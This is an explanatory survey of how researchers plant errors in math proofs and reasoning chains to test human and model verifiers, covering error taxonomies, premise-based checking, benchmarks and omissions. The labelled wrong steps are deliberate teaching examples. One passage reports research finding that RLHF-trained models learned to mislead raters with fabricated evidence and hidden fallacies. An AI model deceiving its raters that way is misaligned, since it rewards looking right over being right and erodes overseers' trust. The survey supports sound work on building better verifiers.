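# Inserting step-level errors into mathematical proofs and reasoning chains

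## Steps, reasoning chains and planted errors

People and language models write mathematical reasoning in steps, and a single bad step can invalidate everything that depends on it. Inserting step-level errors lets researchers study this under controlled conditions. A researcher takes a correct proof or worked solution, makes one step wrong, and records which step it was. The researcher then tests whether a human or machine reader can find the bad step. In a related experiment, a model continues from the bad step, and the researcher checks whether the final answer changes.

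Judging individual steps matters most when there is no answer key. A marker can check a numerical answer against the known result, but a proof has no short answer to check. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hard2Verify* that training models on proofs therefore requires checkers that can judge each step.

### A correct derivation

One short problem will serve as the example throughout. Find all real x with √(2x+3) = x.

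1. Square both sides: 2x + 3 = x².
2. Rearrange: x² − 2x − 3 = 0.
3. Factor: (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0.
4. So x = 3 or x = −1.
5. Check both in the original equation: 3 works, −1 does not.
6. The answer is x = 3.

The argument needs step 5 because squaring can add solutions. Every solution of the original equation also solves 2x + 3 = x², but so does any x for which √(2x+3) = −x. The number −1 is one of these, since √(2·(−1)+3) = 1. Steps 1 to 4 therefore prove only that no number except 3 and −1 can be a solution.

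### Chains and their premises

A *reasoning chain* is a problem together with steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that lead from it to a conclusion. Each step usually depends on only some of the earlier material. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls the earlier steps that a step needs its *premises*. The premises must be enough to check the step, and removing any one of them must make the check impossible. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) counts the problem as step 0, so that it can also be a premise.

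In the example, step 1 depends only on the problem, and steps 2, 3 and 4 each depend only on the previous step. Step 5 uses only the two candidates from step 4 and the original equation. Step 6 depends on step 4, which shows that no other number can be a solution, and on step 5, which shows that only one of the two candidates is a solution.

These links determine which later steps an error can affect. If a slip in the algebra adds a false candidate, step 5 will remove it by checking it against the original equation, but step 5 cannot recover the candidate 3 if a slip loses it.

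### What makes a step wrong

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a solution's correctness by the correctness of its steps. Let P be the problem and H the steps before step sᵢ. V(sᵢ | P, H) equals 1 if the derivation of sᵢ from P and H contains no error of any listed type, and 0 otherwise. The correctness of the whole solution is the product V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ), so an error in any step makes the solution incorrect, even if its last line is correct.

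The *first wrong step* is the earliest step that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. The error there is a *planted error* if somebody deliberately put it into a correct chain, and a *natural error* if a person or model made it without being asked to.

Suppose step 3 of the example reads (x + 3)(x − 1) = 0. This is the first wrong step, since the product expands to x² + 2x − 3. Step 4 then becomes "x = −3 or x = 1", which follows from step 3 but is false. This is an *inherited error*, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an "accumulation error". Checking both numbers in step 5 correctly shows that neither works (√(−3) is not real, and √5 is not 1), which leads to the conclusion in step 6 that the equation has no real solution.

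Researchers do not agree on how to label the steps after the slip:

- Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had annotators mark the first "major mistake" and then counted that step and everything after it as incorrect. Their definition covers false statements, and also any step that the solver would have to undo in order to reach the correct solution.
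- Pandit and colleagues likewise fail any step that derives from an earlier mistake. They give none of the credit that a schoolteacher might allow for consistent working.
- *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. Read literally, that rule passes the false step 4.
- Mukherjee and colleagues give inherited errors a label of their own. By their rule even the true statement in step 5 gets it, because one of its premises is false.

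Under all four conventions, steps 1 and 2 are right and step 3 is wrong. That is a good reason to ask readers to find the first wrong step rather than judge every line.

Inherited errors are also hard for models to recognise. Mukherjee and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on wrong solutions to grade-school word problems. Given the whole preceding chain, the model correctly classified 12% of the inherited errors. When it first identified each step's premises and then judged the step against those alone, it correctly classified about 58%, but its accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%.

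### Final answers, verifiers and process reward models

The *final answer* is the short result at the end of a chain, here "x = 3". It is useful because a computer can check it by comparing strings, but a correct final answer does not show that the steps are correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the reader, a model, the correct answer to help it locate the first error. The prompt also includes a warning that a solution can reach that answer and still contain an earlier false step.

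Uesato and colleagues measured wrong answers and wrong reasoning separately on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their *final-answer error rate* is the share of problems with a wrong result. Their *trace error rate* is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one step is wrong. They compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were right with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The first model had a final-answer error rate of 23.5% and a trace error rate of 19.8%, compared with 22.3% and 11.4% for the second. The raters disagreed enough that the ranges around the two trace error rates overlap widely, so that gap is only suggestive. Whatever its true size, Uesato and colleagues had good reason to keep the measures separate, because an answer key can filter out solutions with wrong final answers but not those that reach the right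 answer through bad reasoning.

A *verifier* is a model that judges whether a solution, or each of its steps, is correct. Some verifiers are ordinary language models instructed to criticise. Others are specially trained, such as a *process reward model*, which gives each step its own score. Uesato and colleagues built theirs by training a language model to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, with human labels as the target. An *outcome reward model* has the same form, but every step in a solution gets the same label, based on whether the final answer is right.

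*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* uses the lowest step score as the score of the whole chain, so high scores on other steps cannot offset a low one. To locate an error, Pandit and colleagues take the first step whose score falls below a fixed threshold. They also object that process reward models in general measure whether a step could still lead to the right answer, which is different from whether the step is correct.

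### From labelled steps to planted errors

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues published work that used 9,856 step labels, derived from human annotation of 1,560 model-written solutions. A month later, *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) planted errors in datasets of known correct reasoning by using a program to alter some of the steps, for instance by deleting a step or spoiling a calculation. It also used model-written chains that people had judged. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released the much larger PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) selected fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had the language model GPT-4o write errors into them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) instead used incorrect solutions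 from PRM800K, and found that GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in only 44% of them, even with a reference solution.

### Why plant an error when natural ones exist

The obvious reason to plant errors is that labelling natural ones takes so much work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues collected natural errors from strong models on olympiad-level problems. Labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took over 500 hours, or more than 15 minutes per step, and most of the annotators had advanced graduate training. Uesato and colleagues worked with far easier problems and still discarded about 20% of their annotations, because the annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. Someone who plants an error already knows where it is. Song and colleagues produced 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels and had people check a tenth of the items. The prompt for planting an error can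 be very short. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) prints one that instructs a model to put exactly one subtle, natural-looking error into a correct solution so that the final answer changes.

Planting also lets the researcher choose the kind of error. Natural mistakes come in mixtures. A model that misreads a condition may go on to miscalculate, and if a reader then objects, it is hard to tell which fault the reader noticed. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors for this reason. They wanted to know how omissions, contradictions and invented details each affect a reader, and so they made chains with one type at a time. (Their chains were moral judgements about pictures with captions, not mathematics, but the logic of the design carries over.)

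The researcher can use the correct original as a control to measure how often readers report errors in sound reasoning. Park and colleagues asked 800 people whether the reasoning chain they saw contained an error. Of those who saw a chain with an omission, 39.4% said yes, but so did 15.5% of those who saw a correct chain. The 39.4% therefore probably includes some people who were suspicious but hadn't noticed the omission. Asking readers to locate the error would identify many of these cases, which a yes-or-no question cannot do.

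Planting errors also makes critiques easier to grade. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and could check whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug. The paper argues that without a known bug, graders may be unable to confirm an obscure complaint and may overlook a serious problem that the critique also missed. Its data partly support this, since graders agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug.

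A standing objection to planted errors is that they may not resemble natural ones, and studies differ on which kind is harder to catch. Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and had it classify each step. It was right 54% of the time on natural errors and 75% on planted ones, and they conclude that planted errors can overstate a model's ability. McAleese and colleagues found the reverse for people, who had more trouble catching inserted bugs than the natural bugs in the comparison set. The choice of bugs helps explain the difference. A human rater had already caught the natural bugs, while contractors had to test each inserted bug against a model critic and show that the critic could miss it. Difficulty depends on how people made or collected the errors, so knowing only that an error was planted isn't enough to predict how hard it is to catch.

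### Human feedback and the errors that raters miss

Much of the interest in planted errors comes from how developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. A rater who overlooks a false step and approves the solution rewards that step. If raters consistently overlook one type of error, their ratings provide no signal for removing it, and training may make it more common where it makes an answer look better.

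In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a program. After RLHF, people approved the outputs more often, though the outputs were barely more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions (from 41.0% to 65.1%, with a task-specific reward model) and by 18.3 points on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or fabricated evidence and with arguments that hid subtle causal fallacies.

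Wen and colleagues could count the misses because they chose tasks with trustworthy answers, namely multiple-choice questions that untimed readers had settled and programs that either pass or fail a set of tests. A step in the middle of a proof usually has no such test, but planting an error creates a step that is known to be wrong. Researchers can mix corrupted chains with clean ones and give them to raters under ordinary working conditions. The *miss rate* is the share of planted errors that the raters let through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct steps or solutions that they mark as wrong. Both rates are necessary because a rater could avoid all misses by rejecting everything, or all false alarms by approving everything.

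## Wrong algebra and invalid inference

This section distinguishes two kinds of error by how a reader can catch them. Wrong algebra can be caught by redoing the calculation in the step. An invalid inference contains no miscalculation, so the reader has to go back to the steps it relies on.

*Wrong algebra* is a calculation or rewriting that breaks a rule of arithmetic or algebra. A reader can see the error by comparing the lines before and after the operation, without knowing anything else about the problem. An *invalid inference* is a conclusion that does not follow from the step's premises, even if every calculation in the step is right.

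### Three corrupted steps

Step 2 of the running example subtracts 2x + 3 from both sides of 2x + 3 = x², which gives x² − 2x − 3 = 0. Suppose the step reads x² − 2x + 3 = 0 instead, with the 3 moved across the equals sign without changing sign. This step subtracts 2x + 3 from the left side but 2x − 3 from the right, and an equation stays true only if both sides change by the same amount.

The error can instead go in step 3, with step 2 left unchanged, so that step 3 reads (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0. Factoring must produce an equal expression, but by the distributive law this product is x² − 4x + 3, not x² − 2x − 3.

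Replacing the check in step 5 with "squaring never changes the solutions, so both values hold" creates an invalid inference. The new step contains no calculation to recheck. Its error is to reverse an implication, since a² = b² does not imply a = b even though a = b implies a² = b².

The wording of a step affects whether a reader can spot wrong algebra from that step alone. In "Rearrange: x² − 2x + 3 = 0", the equation looks fine by itself, and the sign error shows only when it is compared with the original equation, 2x + 3 = x². The step must include both equations for the error to be visible within it.

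### Premise-augmented reasoning chains

Mukherjee and colleagues turned the two tests into a procedure. They call a chain in which every step carries a list of its premises a *premise-augmented reasoning chain*, or PARC. A model compiles the lists from the problem and the solution so far. Three checks follow:

1. *Mathematical error.* The model receives the step alone, without the problem or any other step, and looks for a wrong arithmetic or algebraic result. A step with no calculation in it passes.
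2. *Logical inconsistency.* The model receives the step, the problem and the listed premises. It must assume that the premises are correct and decide whether the step follows from them.
3. *Inherited error.* This check needs no model. A program follows the links between steps and marks any step that passed both other checks but has a wrong step among its premises.

The corrupted step 5 passes the mathematical check and fails the logical one, as it should. But "Rearrange: x² − 2x + 3 = 0" on its own also passes the mathematical check, because it shows no operation to redo. It fails only when the model compares it with step 1, so the procedure would label a simple sign error a logical inconsistency. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models often confused these two error types, and they merged the two types before scoring. Their results therefore cannot show whether wrong algebra or invalid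 inference is harder to catch.

They tested the procedure on 607 chains, on problems ranging from grade-school exercises to competition mathematics. Of these chains, 203 reached the right answer, 214 contained natural errors, and 190 contained errors that GPT-4o had inserted. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the reference labels. Two authors inspected 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five. The labels include 321 mathematical errors, 443 logical inconsistencies and 741 errors inherited from earlier steps, which make up about half of the total.

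Finding the premises was the easy part for the larger models. Llama 3.1 70B found about 98% of them on GSM8K and 97% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also named many steps that were not premises, but this only adds clutter and is less serious than missing a premise, which can make a step impossible to check.

Giving GPT-4o premises instead of the full chain raised its accuracy at classifying steps from 69% to 80% on GSM8K and from 67% to 76% on MATH. The same change lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, from 60% to 55% on MATH. Llama rejected more sound work, with its accuracy on correct solutions dropping from 91% to 51%.

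As with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o gained most on inherited errors. On wrong GSM8K solutions, its accuracy rose from 13% to 45% on these errors and from 48% to 55% on all others. The shorter context may not explain all of that difference, because the model had to recognise inherited errors itself when given the full chain, while under PARC a program assigns the label once the model has caught the bad premise.

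Later tools still use premise lists but check the steps differently. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a tool that sets aside sentences with nothing to verify, such as "let us consider this approach", then checks the remaining steps by looking up facts and applying formal logic.

### The nine error types of EIC-Math

A year before PARC, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) published a finer classification in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They defined nine types of error and built a dataset around them, EIC-Math (for "error identification and correction"). They gave GPT-4 a rule for each type and had it plant errors in correct solutions to problems from GSM8K and from MathQA, a harder set of exam-style questions. This produced 100 cases per type from each source, or 1,800 in all. Each case has one planted error, and later steps that use the bad result change to match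 it. Li and colleagues discarded cases in which the final answer still came out right. Human evaluators checked 180 cases and judged that 92.5% met the requirements.

Most of the sample corruptions start from the same problem. Tony goes to a store 4 miles away on three days. On Sunday he walks at 2 miles per hour, and on Tuesday and Thursday he runs at 10. The trips take 120, 24 and 24 minutes, so the average is 168/3 = 56 minutes.

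| Type | What goes wrong | Planted example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | The result of an operation | 168/3 = 55 |
| Counting error | A count | Three days become two: 168/2 = 84 |
| Context value error | A number from the problem | Tony runs at 20 mph, not 10: 4/20 = 0.2 |
| Contradictory step | A number from an earlier step | 140 replaces 120: 140 + 24 + 24 = 188 |
| Unit conversion error | A conversion | An hour has 50 minutes: 2 × 50 = 100 |
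| Operator error | One operation | 168 + 3 = 171 |
| Formula confusion error | The choice of formula | Perimeter for area, in a different problem: a 3-by-7-foot doorway gets 3 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 20 square feet |
| Hallucination | An invented fact | Road congestion adds 20 minutes |
| Missing step | A necessary step is absent | Nobody converts Sunday's 2 hours: 2 + 24 + 24 = 50 |

Redoing the arithmetic exposes only the calculation error. Calculations elsewhere, such as 168/2 = 84 and 2 × 50 = 100, are correct. To reject the other examples, a reader needs the problem, an earlier step, or a fact such as the number of minutes in an hour. By the two tests above, the calculation error is the only one of the nine types that is wrong algebra. The missing step is an omission, and the rest are closer to invalid inference, although a false conversion rate is a gap in knowledge rather than logic.

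Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, on four tasks: detecting whether a solution contained an error, finding the first wrong step, naming the type of error, and correcting the solution. Averaged over all models and tasks, calculation errors were the hardest, at 26.3% accuracy, and hallucinations the easiest, at 45.6%. On finding the wrong step alone, the models averaged 20.3% for calculation errors and 33.7% over all error types. GPT-4, by far the best model, scored 60.6% on calculation errors and 76.2% overall.

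These models failed most often on calculation errors, which a reader could find with a pocket calculator. The models had no calculator and were unreliable at arithmetic, and 55 looks as plausible as 56 until someone does the division. The scores should also be read with care, because all 1,800 cases contain an error, so a model that rejected everything would score perfectly on whether an error exists. This may be why the small LLaMA-2 7B did comparatively well on calculation errors.

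The models were even worse at naming the type of error. They correctly labelled 2.9% of missing steps and 8.2% of operator errors. Many of the wrong labels were "calculation error". Across several prompts on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 labelled 145 of 392 operator errors as calculation errors and only 31 as operator errors. This confusion is understandable, since writing "168 + 3 = 171" instead of dividing is a mistake in calculating an average. But it makes statistics based on a model's own labels less reliable. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction (2026)* reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's natural errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of a DeepSeek model's. Each model had labelled its own mistakes, so the 62% may partly reflect GPT-3.5's tendency to overuse that label.

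Li and colleagues found that telling a model which type of error to look for helped it locate the wrong step. On GSM8K, the share of cases in which GPT-3.5 found the step doubled from 14.7% to 29.4%, while GPT-4's share rose less, from 84.3% to 87.8%.

### Are calculation errors still hard to find?

The answer is probably yes for many current models, though the best recent evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 model-written solutions to science and logic problems and had people mark the first wrong step and its type. These errors occurred naturally. A *computational error* is a miscalculation, and a *logical error* is a conclusion the available information does not support. These two types match wrong algebra and invalid inference fairly well.

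The four best general-purpose models in the study missed an average of 36.3% of computational errors and 25.1% of logical ones. GPT-5.5 missed 43.2% of computational errors and 16.5% of logical ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite pattern, missing 18.9% of computational errors and 28.1% of logical ones.

The average gap between computational and logical errors partly reflects a difference between chemistry and logic puzzles, since almost half of the errors in the chemistry solutions were computational, while four of the five kinds of logic problem had none. The measure also widens the gap, because a model that objects to a sound step before the real error can no longer miss that error, and the models did this slightly more often on chains with logical errors. If both failures count, the models went wrong on 64.2% of the computational errors and 55.1% of the logical ones, a smaller gap.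 Sun and colleagues also ran these tests with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised GPT-5.5's average score over all subjects from 50.1 to 58.9 out of 100, so its miss rates probably understate what it can do.

The four best process reward models in the study missed 67.2% of errors that came from false background knowledge, compared with 54.7% of computational errors and 50.5% of logical ones.

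### A theorem without its hypothesis

The corrupted step 5 relies on a true theorem but omits its hypothesis. Squaring both sides of an equation preserves the solutions as long as neither side is negative. The square root in the example is never negative, but the other side is x, which is negative at x = −1.

By the two tests this is an invalid inference, because the calculation is sound but the premises do not establish the theorem's conditions. Published lists of error types put this mistake in different categories. A checking prompt in *NeuReasoner* (2026) has a "domain violation" category that covers both division by zero and theorems used outside their valid conditions. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains one model to plant errors and another to catch them, counts wrong factorisations as calculation errors and has a separate type for misused rules and properties. Under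 the instructions that Mukherjee and colleagues wrote for o1-preview, the same mistake could be a mathematical error ("wrong formula application"), a logical error ("unsupported assumption"), or a planning error in the solution as a whole (an inapplicable theorem).

Recording which hypothesis is missing probably matters more than recording the error's category, because the missing hypothesis is what a reader must notice. Hypotheses often go unstated. In its verifier instructions, *OPV (2025)* warns of errors hidden this way and recommends looking for a counterexample. Here, 1 and −1 are enough, since they have the same square but are not equal.

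### A false statement that follows from an earlier one

If step 4 uses the corrupted step 3, (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0, to conclude that x = 3 or x = 1, it contains an *inherited error*, not a second inserted one. Step 4 passes both tests if the reader accepts its premises, but the premise from step 3 is false.

How to label such steps depends partly on what the labels are for. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph (2025)* discards everything after the first wrong step, so later steps need no label. In *AudioProcessBench (2026)*, a dataset of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step counts as correct if it only restates the current position, and as incorrect if it uses the earlier error to get further. Such an incorrect step is given the same error type as the original error where possible. Under that rule, step 4 would be labeled as wrong algebra, although it contains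 no algebra error.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, approach the problem by controlling which premises a step may use. A model judges each step using only earlier claims that it has already accepted. Often the model is unsure, so it gives a probability p that the step follows, and the procedure keeps the step as a premise with probability p. It repeats the whole run N times and gives each step the average of its probabilities as a score. To bring all m scores within ε of their true averages with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

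N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

A six-step chain with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 requires 275 runs. The guarantee covers only sampling randomness. If the model consistently expands (x − 3)(x − 1) as x² − 2x − 3, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the algebra error.

If the model rejects step 3, step 4 loses its support and receives a low score. Step 5, which PARC labels an inherited error, can score higher under the procedure of You and colleagues if its substitution is correct, because whether a number satisfies the original equation depends only on that equation. Their label seems better for deciding which statements to trust, and PARC's for finding which lines a solver has to revisit.

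On long artificial chains built to contain inherited errors, You and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.3% for their method, 27.6 points above the competition. (An F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of objections that were justified.) The advantage disappeared on the errors that Song and colleagues planted in mathematical solutions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, You and colleagues' method scored 64.0%, and the simple approach of reading the whole chain at once scored 64.3%. With the small open model Qwen3-4B, it scored 63.6% and the simple approach scored 67.5%.

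Errors that later steps inherit are also hard to locate, because readers may object only once the consequences look strange. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models placed misreadings of the question much later in students' solutions than they occurred, but found no consistent drift for calculation and unit errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, conclude that checking each step against what comes before it isn't enough, and they also ask whether the step is a valid basis for the next one.

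In the running example, suppose step 2 is corrupted to x² − 2x + 3 = 0 and step 3 is left as (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0. A hurried reader may miss the error in step 2 but notice that step 3 does not follow from it. The mismatch is evidence of an error nearby, but it would look the same if step 2 were right and step 3 wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add a stage that compares the candidate steps. A perfect checker would not need to look ahead in this case, because it would already have rejected step 2 by comparing it with step 1. Looking ahead is useful because real checkers miss plausible errors.

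### A true statement with a bad argument

Finally, suppose step 5 reads "3 works, because the larger root of the quadratic always solves the original equation". 3 does work, but the reason is false. The equation √(2x+3) = −x is a counterexample, since squaring it gives the same quadratic but its only solution is −1, the smaller root.

This step is correct if a step is only its conclusion, since anyone can substitute 3 into the equation and confirm it, but it is an invalid inference if a step includes the reason it gives. The logical check in PARC allows both readings because it depends on whether the model can infer the step from its premises. A lenient model may supply a good argument of its own and never examine the one on the page. In a proof, a step should surely include its reason, because the purpose of a proof is to provide the argument.

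Models find it harder to identify what justifies a proof step than to judge whether the step is valid. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism (2026)*, models had to name the equations that justify each step of a proof. In the large majority of their mistakes, they correctly treated the step as valid but cited equations that did not justify it. When the planted error is in a step's justification, the grader therefore needs to ask readers for the reason as well as the verdict, because a reader could answer "step 5 is correct" after checking only the number.

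## Missing cases and missing justification

A proof can also contain an *omission*, an error in which something necessary is left out, such as a case, a condition or a justification. Every statement and calculation in the proof may still be correct. A reader can find a false statement by checking the statements one at a time, but to find an omission, the reader has to work out what a complete proof would contain and notice what is missing.

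*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark on advanced proofs, distinguishes an "incomplete argument" from false mathematical claims and computational errors. It counts an argument as incomplete if it lacks a necessary case, a boundary condition or a key derivation, or if it stops before reaching its conclusion.

### Cases, conditions and unproved claims

Omissions differ in what is absent:

- *Missing case:* the argument covers only some of the possibilities.
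- *Missing condition:* a step is valid only if some condition holds, and the proof never establishes that it does.
- *Unproved claim:* the argument relies on a statement and gives no reason for it.

Missing cases often come from a bad division into cases. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which lists common failures in model-written proofs, gives the example of sorting functions into those that are always positive, always zero and always negative. This leaves out functions that change sign. The paper also has separate entries for ignoring edge cases, such as endpoints, and for inferring a universal claim from a few convenient examples.

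A missing condition can be small. In one proof from *AdvancedMathBench*, a model took limits at z − δ and z + δ without ensuring that the relevant distribution function was continuous there. Convergence in distribution guarantees the limit only at points where that function is continuous. A distribution function has at most countably many jumps, so a suitable δ always exists, and one more sentence would have repaired the proof.

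The same mistake can be a false statement or an omission, depending on how the solver writes it. "Squaring never changes the solutions" is a false rule that a reader can object to. If the solver squares both sides without comment and never checks the results in the original equation, the mistake is a missing check, with no false rule stated.

Replacing step 5 of the running example with "only 3 satisfies the original equation" introduces an unproved claim. The claim is true, but the solver has not shown it. Under-justified claims also appear in *Hard2Verify*, and *PRMBENCH* scores missing conditions separately.

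### Three incomplete arguments

Suppose the solver in the running example goes from (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0 straight to "so x = 3". The final answer is right, but the case x = −1 is missing. The problem itself rules out −1, because x equals a square root and so cannot be negative. Because √(2x+3) = x holds exactly when 2x + 3 = x² and x ≥ 0, adding "since x ≥ 0" would exclude −1 and make a separate check of 3 unnecessary.

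Whether this step is wrong depends on how much missing justification the reader supplies. A lenient reader could accept it, because x = 3 follows from step 3 and the problem together. A strict reader would reject it, because the solver gives no reason for dropping the other root and may have forgotten it. If the original problem had been x² − 2x − 3 = 0, the same line would have lost a valid solution.

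A solver given the equation x³ = 4x divides both sides by x, gets x² = 4, and concludes that x = 2 or x = −2. Dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, and the solver omitted this condition, so the answer is missing the solution x = 0. Both numbers in the answer are correct solutions, so neither looks suspicious. The solver could have avoided the error by factoring the equation as x(x − 2)(x + 2) = 0, or by dealing with x = 0 before dividing.

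Suppose a proof that n² + n is even for every integer n reads, "Let n = 2k. Then n² + n = 4k² + 2k = 2(2k² + k), which is even." The theorem is true and the algebra is right, but the proof covers only even n. It also needs the odd case, where n = 2k + 1 and n² + n = (2k + 1)(2k + 2) = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1), which is even.

A proof that omits a case is wrong even when its theorem is true and the gap is easy to fill, because the same argument would support a false theorem just as well. For example, it appears to prove that n² is always even. If n = 2k, then n² = 4k², which is even. Again the algebra is right and the odd case is missing, but here the claim fails for odd n.

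### When leaving something out is legitimate

Nearly every published proof leaves something out. Drawing on interviews with mathematicians about how they referee papers, Andersen (2020) reports in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose. Refereeing limits some kinds of intentional gap but does not remove them all.

What counts as a gap depends on what counts as a valid inference, as Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, argues. Hamami considers three standards based on *formal derivations*, which are proofs written entirely in the symbols and rules of a logical system:

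1. An inference is valid only if the writer has supplied a formal derivation. By this standard most ordinary proofs are full of gaps.
2. An inference is valid if a formal derivation exists. This is far too generous. Mathematicians have produced a computer-checked derivation of the prime number theorem, so a "proof" that jumped from the axioms to the theorem in one step would have no gap.
3. An inference is valid if somebody could routinely produce a formal derivation. This is closest to what defenders of formal rigour seem to mean, but "routinely" has no clear meaning, and experience with proof-checking software suggests that the translation is almost never routine.

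Hamami prefers an account by the philosopher Dag Prawitz, in which a valid inference is an operation that turns justifications for the premises into a justification for the conclusion. This account fits the proof about n² + n well, because taking out the factor 2 justifies the conclusion for even n, but no operation in the proof justifies it for odd n.

People who grade proofs need a more practical rule for omissions. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds marked over 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Their guidelines specified which omissions were acceptable, since judges would otherwise have been inconsistent or too strict. Omitting an obvious step or an easily settled edge case is a minor fault, but a proof fails if the writer calls a non-obvious step trivial or leaves out heavy algebra.

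Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and better instructions could not have prevented those disagreements. A written standard can apparently settle most borderline omissions, although the 90.4% agreement covers all kinds of errors, not only omissions.

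Even a good standard for justification depends on the intended reader. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that an expert may prefer a compressed argument and supply the omitted steps, while a novice benefits from seeing them. Someone confirming a new result also wants the detail. In the running example, a mathematician would hardly mind if the solver dropped −1 without comment. But in a school exercise on equations with square roots, the teacher probably set the problem to test that step.

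A researcher who plants an omission should therefore decide what kind of reader the argument is written for and tell the people or models being tested. Otherwise, a person or model that accepts "so x = 3" may have missed the gap or may have thought it too obvious to mention, and the score will be the same in both cases.

Graders can also be too charitable and mistake a false claim for a missing justification. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines 50 solutions on which ProofGrader, a model that scores proofs, repeatedly differed from experts by at least two points. Sometimes a proof depended on a false universal claim, and ProofGrader gave partial credit as if the writer had merely failed to justify it. The two proofs about even numbers show why this mistake is easy to make. Both omit the odd case, and a reader has to attempt that case to learn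 that only one of the gaps can be filled.

### Correctness and completeness

Checking each proposed answer cannot reveal an answer that nobody proposed. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes this using two guarantees. Let P(x) mean that x satisfies the problem, and let C be the set of proposed answers.

- *Correctness:* for every c in C, P(c) is true. Every proposed answer works.
- *Completeness:* for every x, if P(x) is true then x is in C. No answer is missing.

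Neither guarantee implies the other. For x³ = 4x, the set {−2, 2} is correct but incomplete because it omits the solution 0, and {−2, 0, 2, 5} is complete but incorrect because 5 is not a solution. In the running example, steps 1 to 4 establish completeness and step 5 establishes correctness.

Yin reports that a system combining a language model with a symbolic checker accepted an incomplete answer. The system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose true answer was {0, 2}. The checker substituted 2, which worked, and passed the answer. It could not detect the missing 0 because it tested only the values it received. The remedy was to have a symbolic solver compute the whole solution set and compare it with the proposed one. This comparison rejects {2} because it lacks 0.

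Testing more points does not guarantee finding a missing case or gap. In a run of 20 problems, the system checked some answers at a finite sample of values and wrongly passed three of them. In all three, the missing value or gap lay outside the sample.

The solver's verdict is reliable only if the solver is complete, so Yin wants its domain declared in advance (for instance, polynomial equations up to the fourth degree). Even formal proof checking leaves a related problem. A proof assistant, which is software that checks formal proofs, can confirm that n² + n is even for every even n, but someone still has to notice that the intended theorem isn't limited to even n.

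Yin acknowledges that the distinction is old in the theory of program verification, and the argument rests more on logic than on the experiments. The experiments were small and did not show that the checking improved accuracy. The language model alone solved all 20 problems in each of three runs, while the full system solved 16, 15 and 13.

### Wrong and missing entries in answer keys

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how much harder it is for models to notice a missing item than a wrong one. Their material was vocabulary, not mathematics. They took 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and treated each set as the answer key to a question such as "which words can mean this?" A model reviewed the key in one of three versions:

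- the original;
- the original with two wrong words added, such as an antonym or a broader term;
- the original with two valid words deleted.

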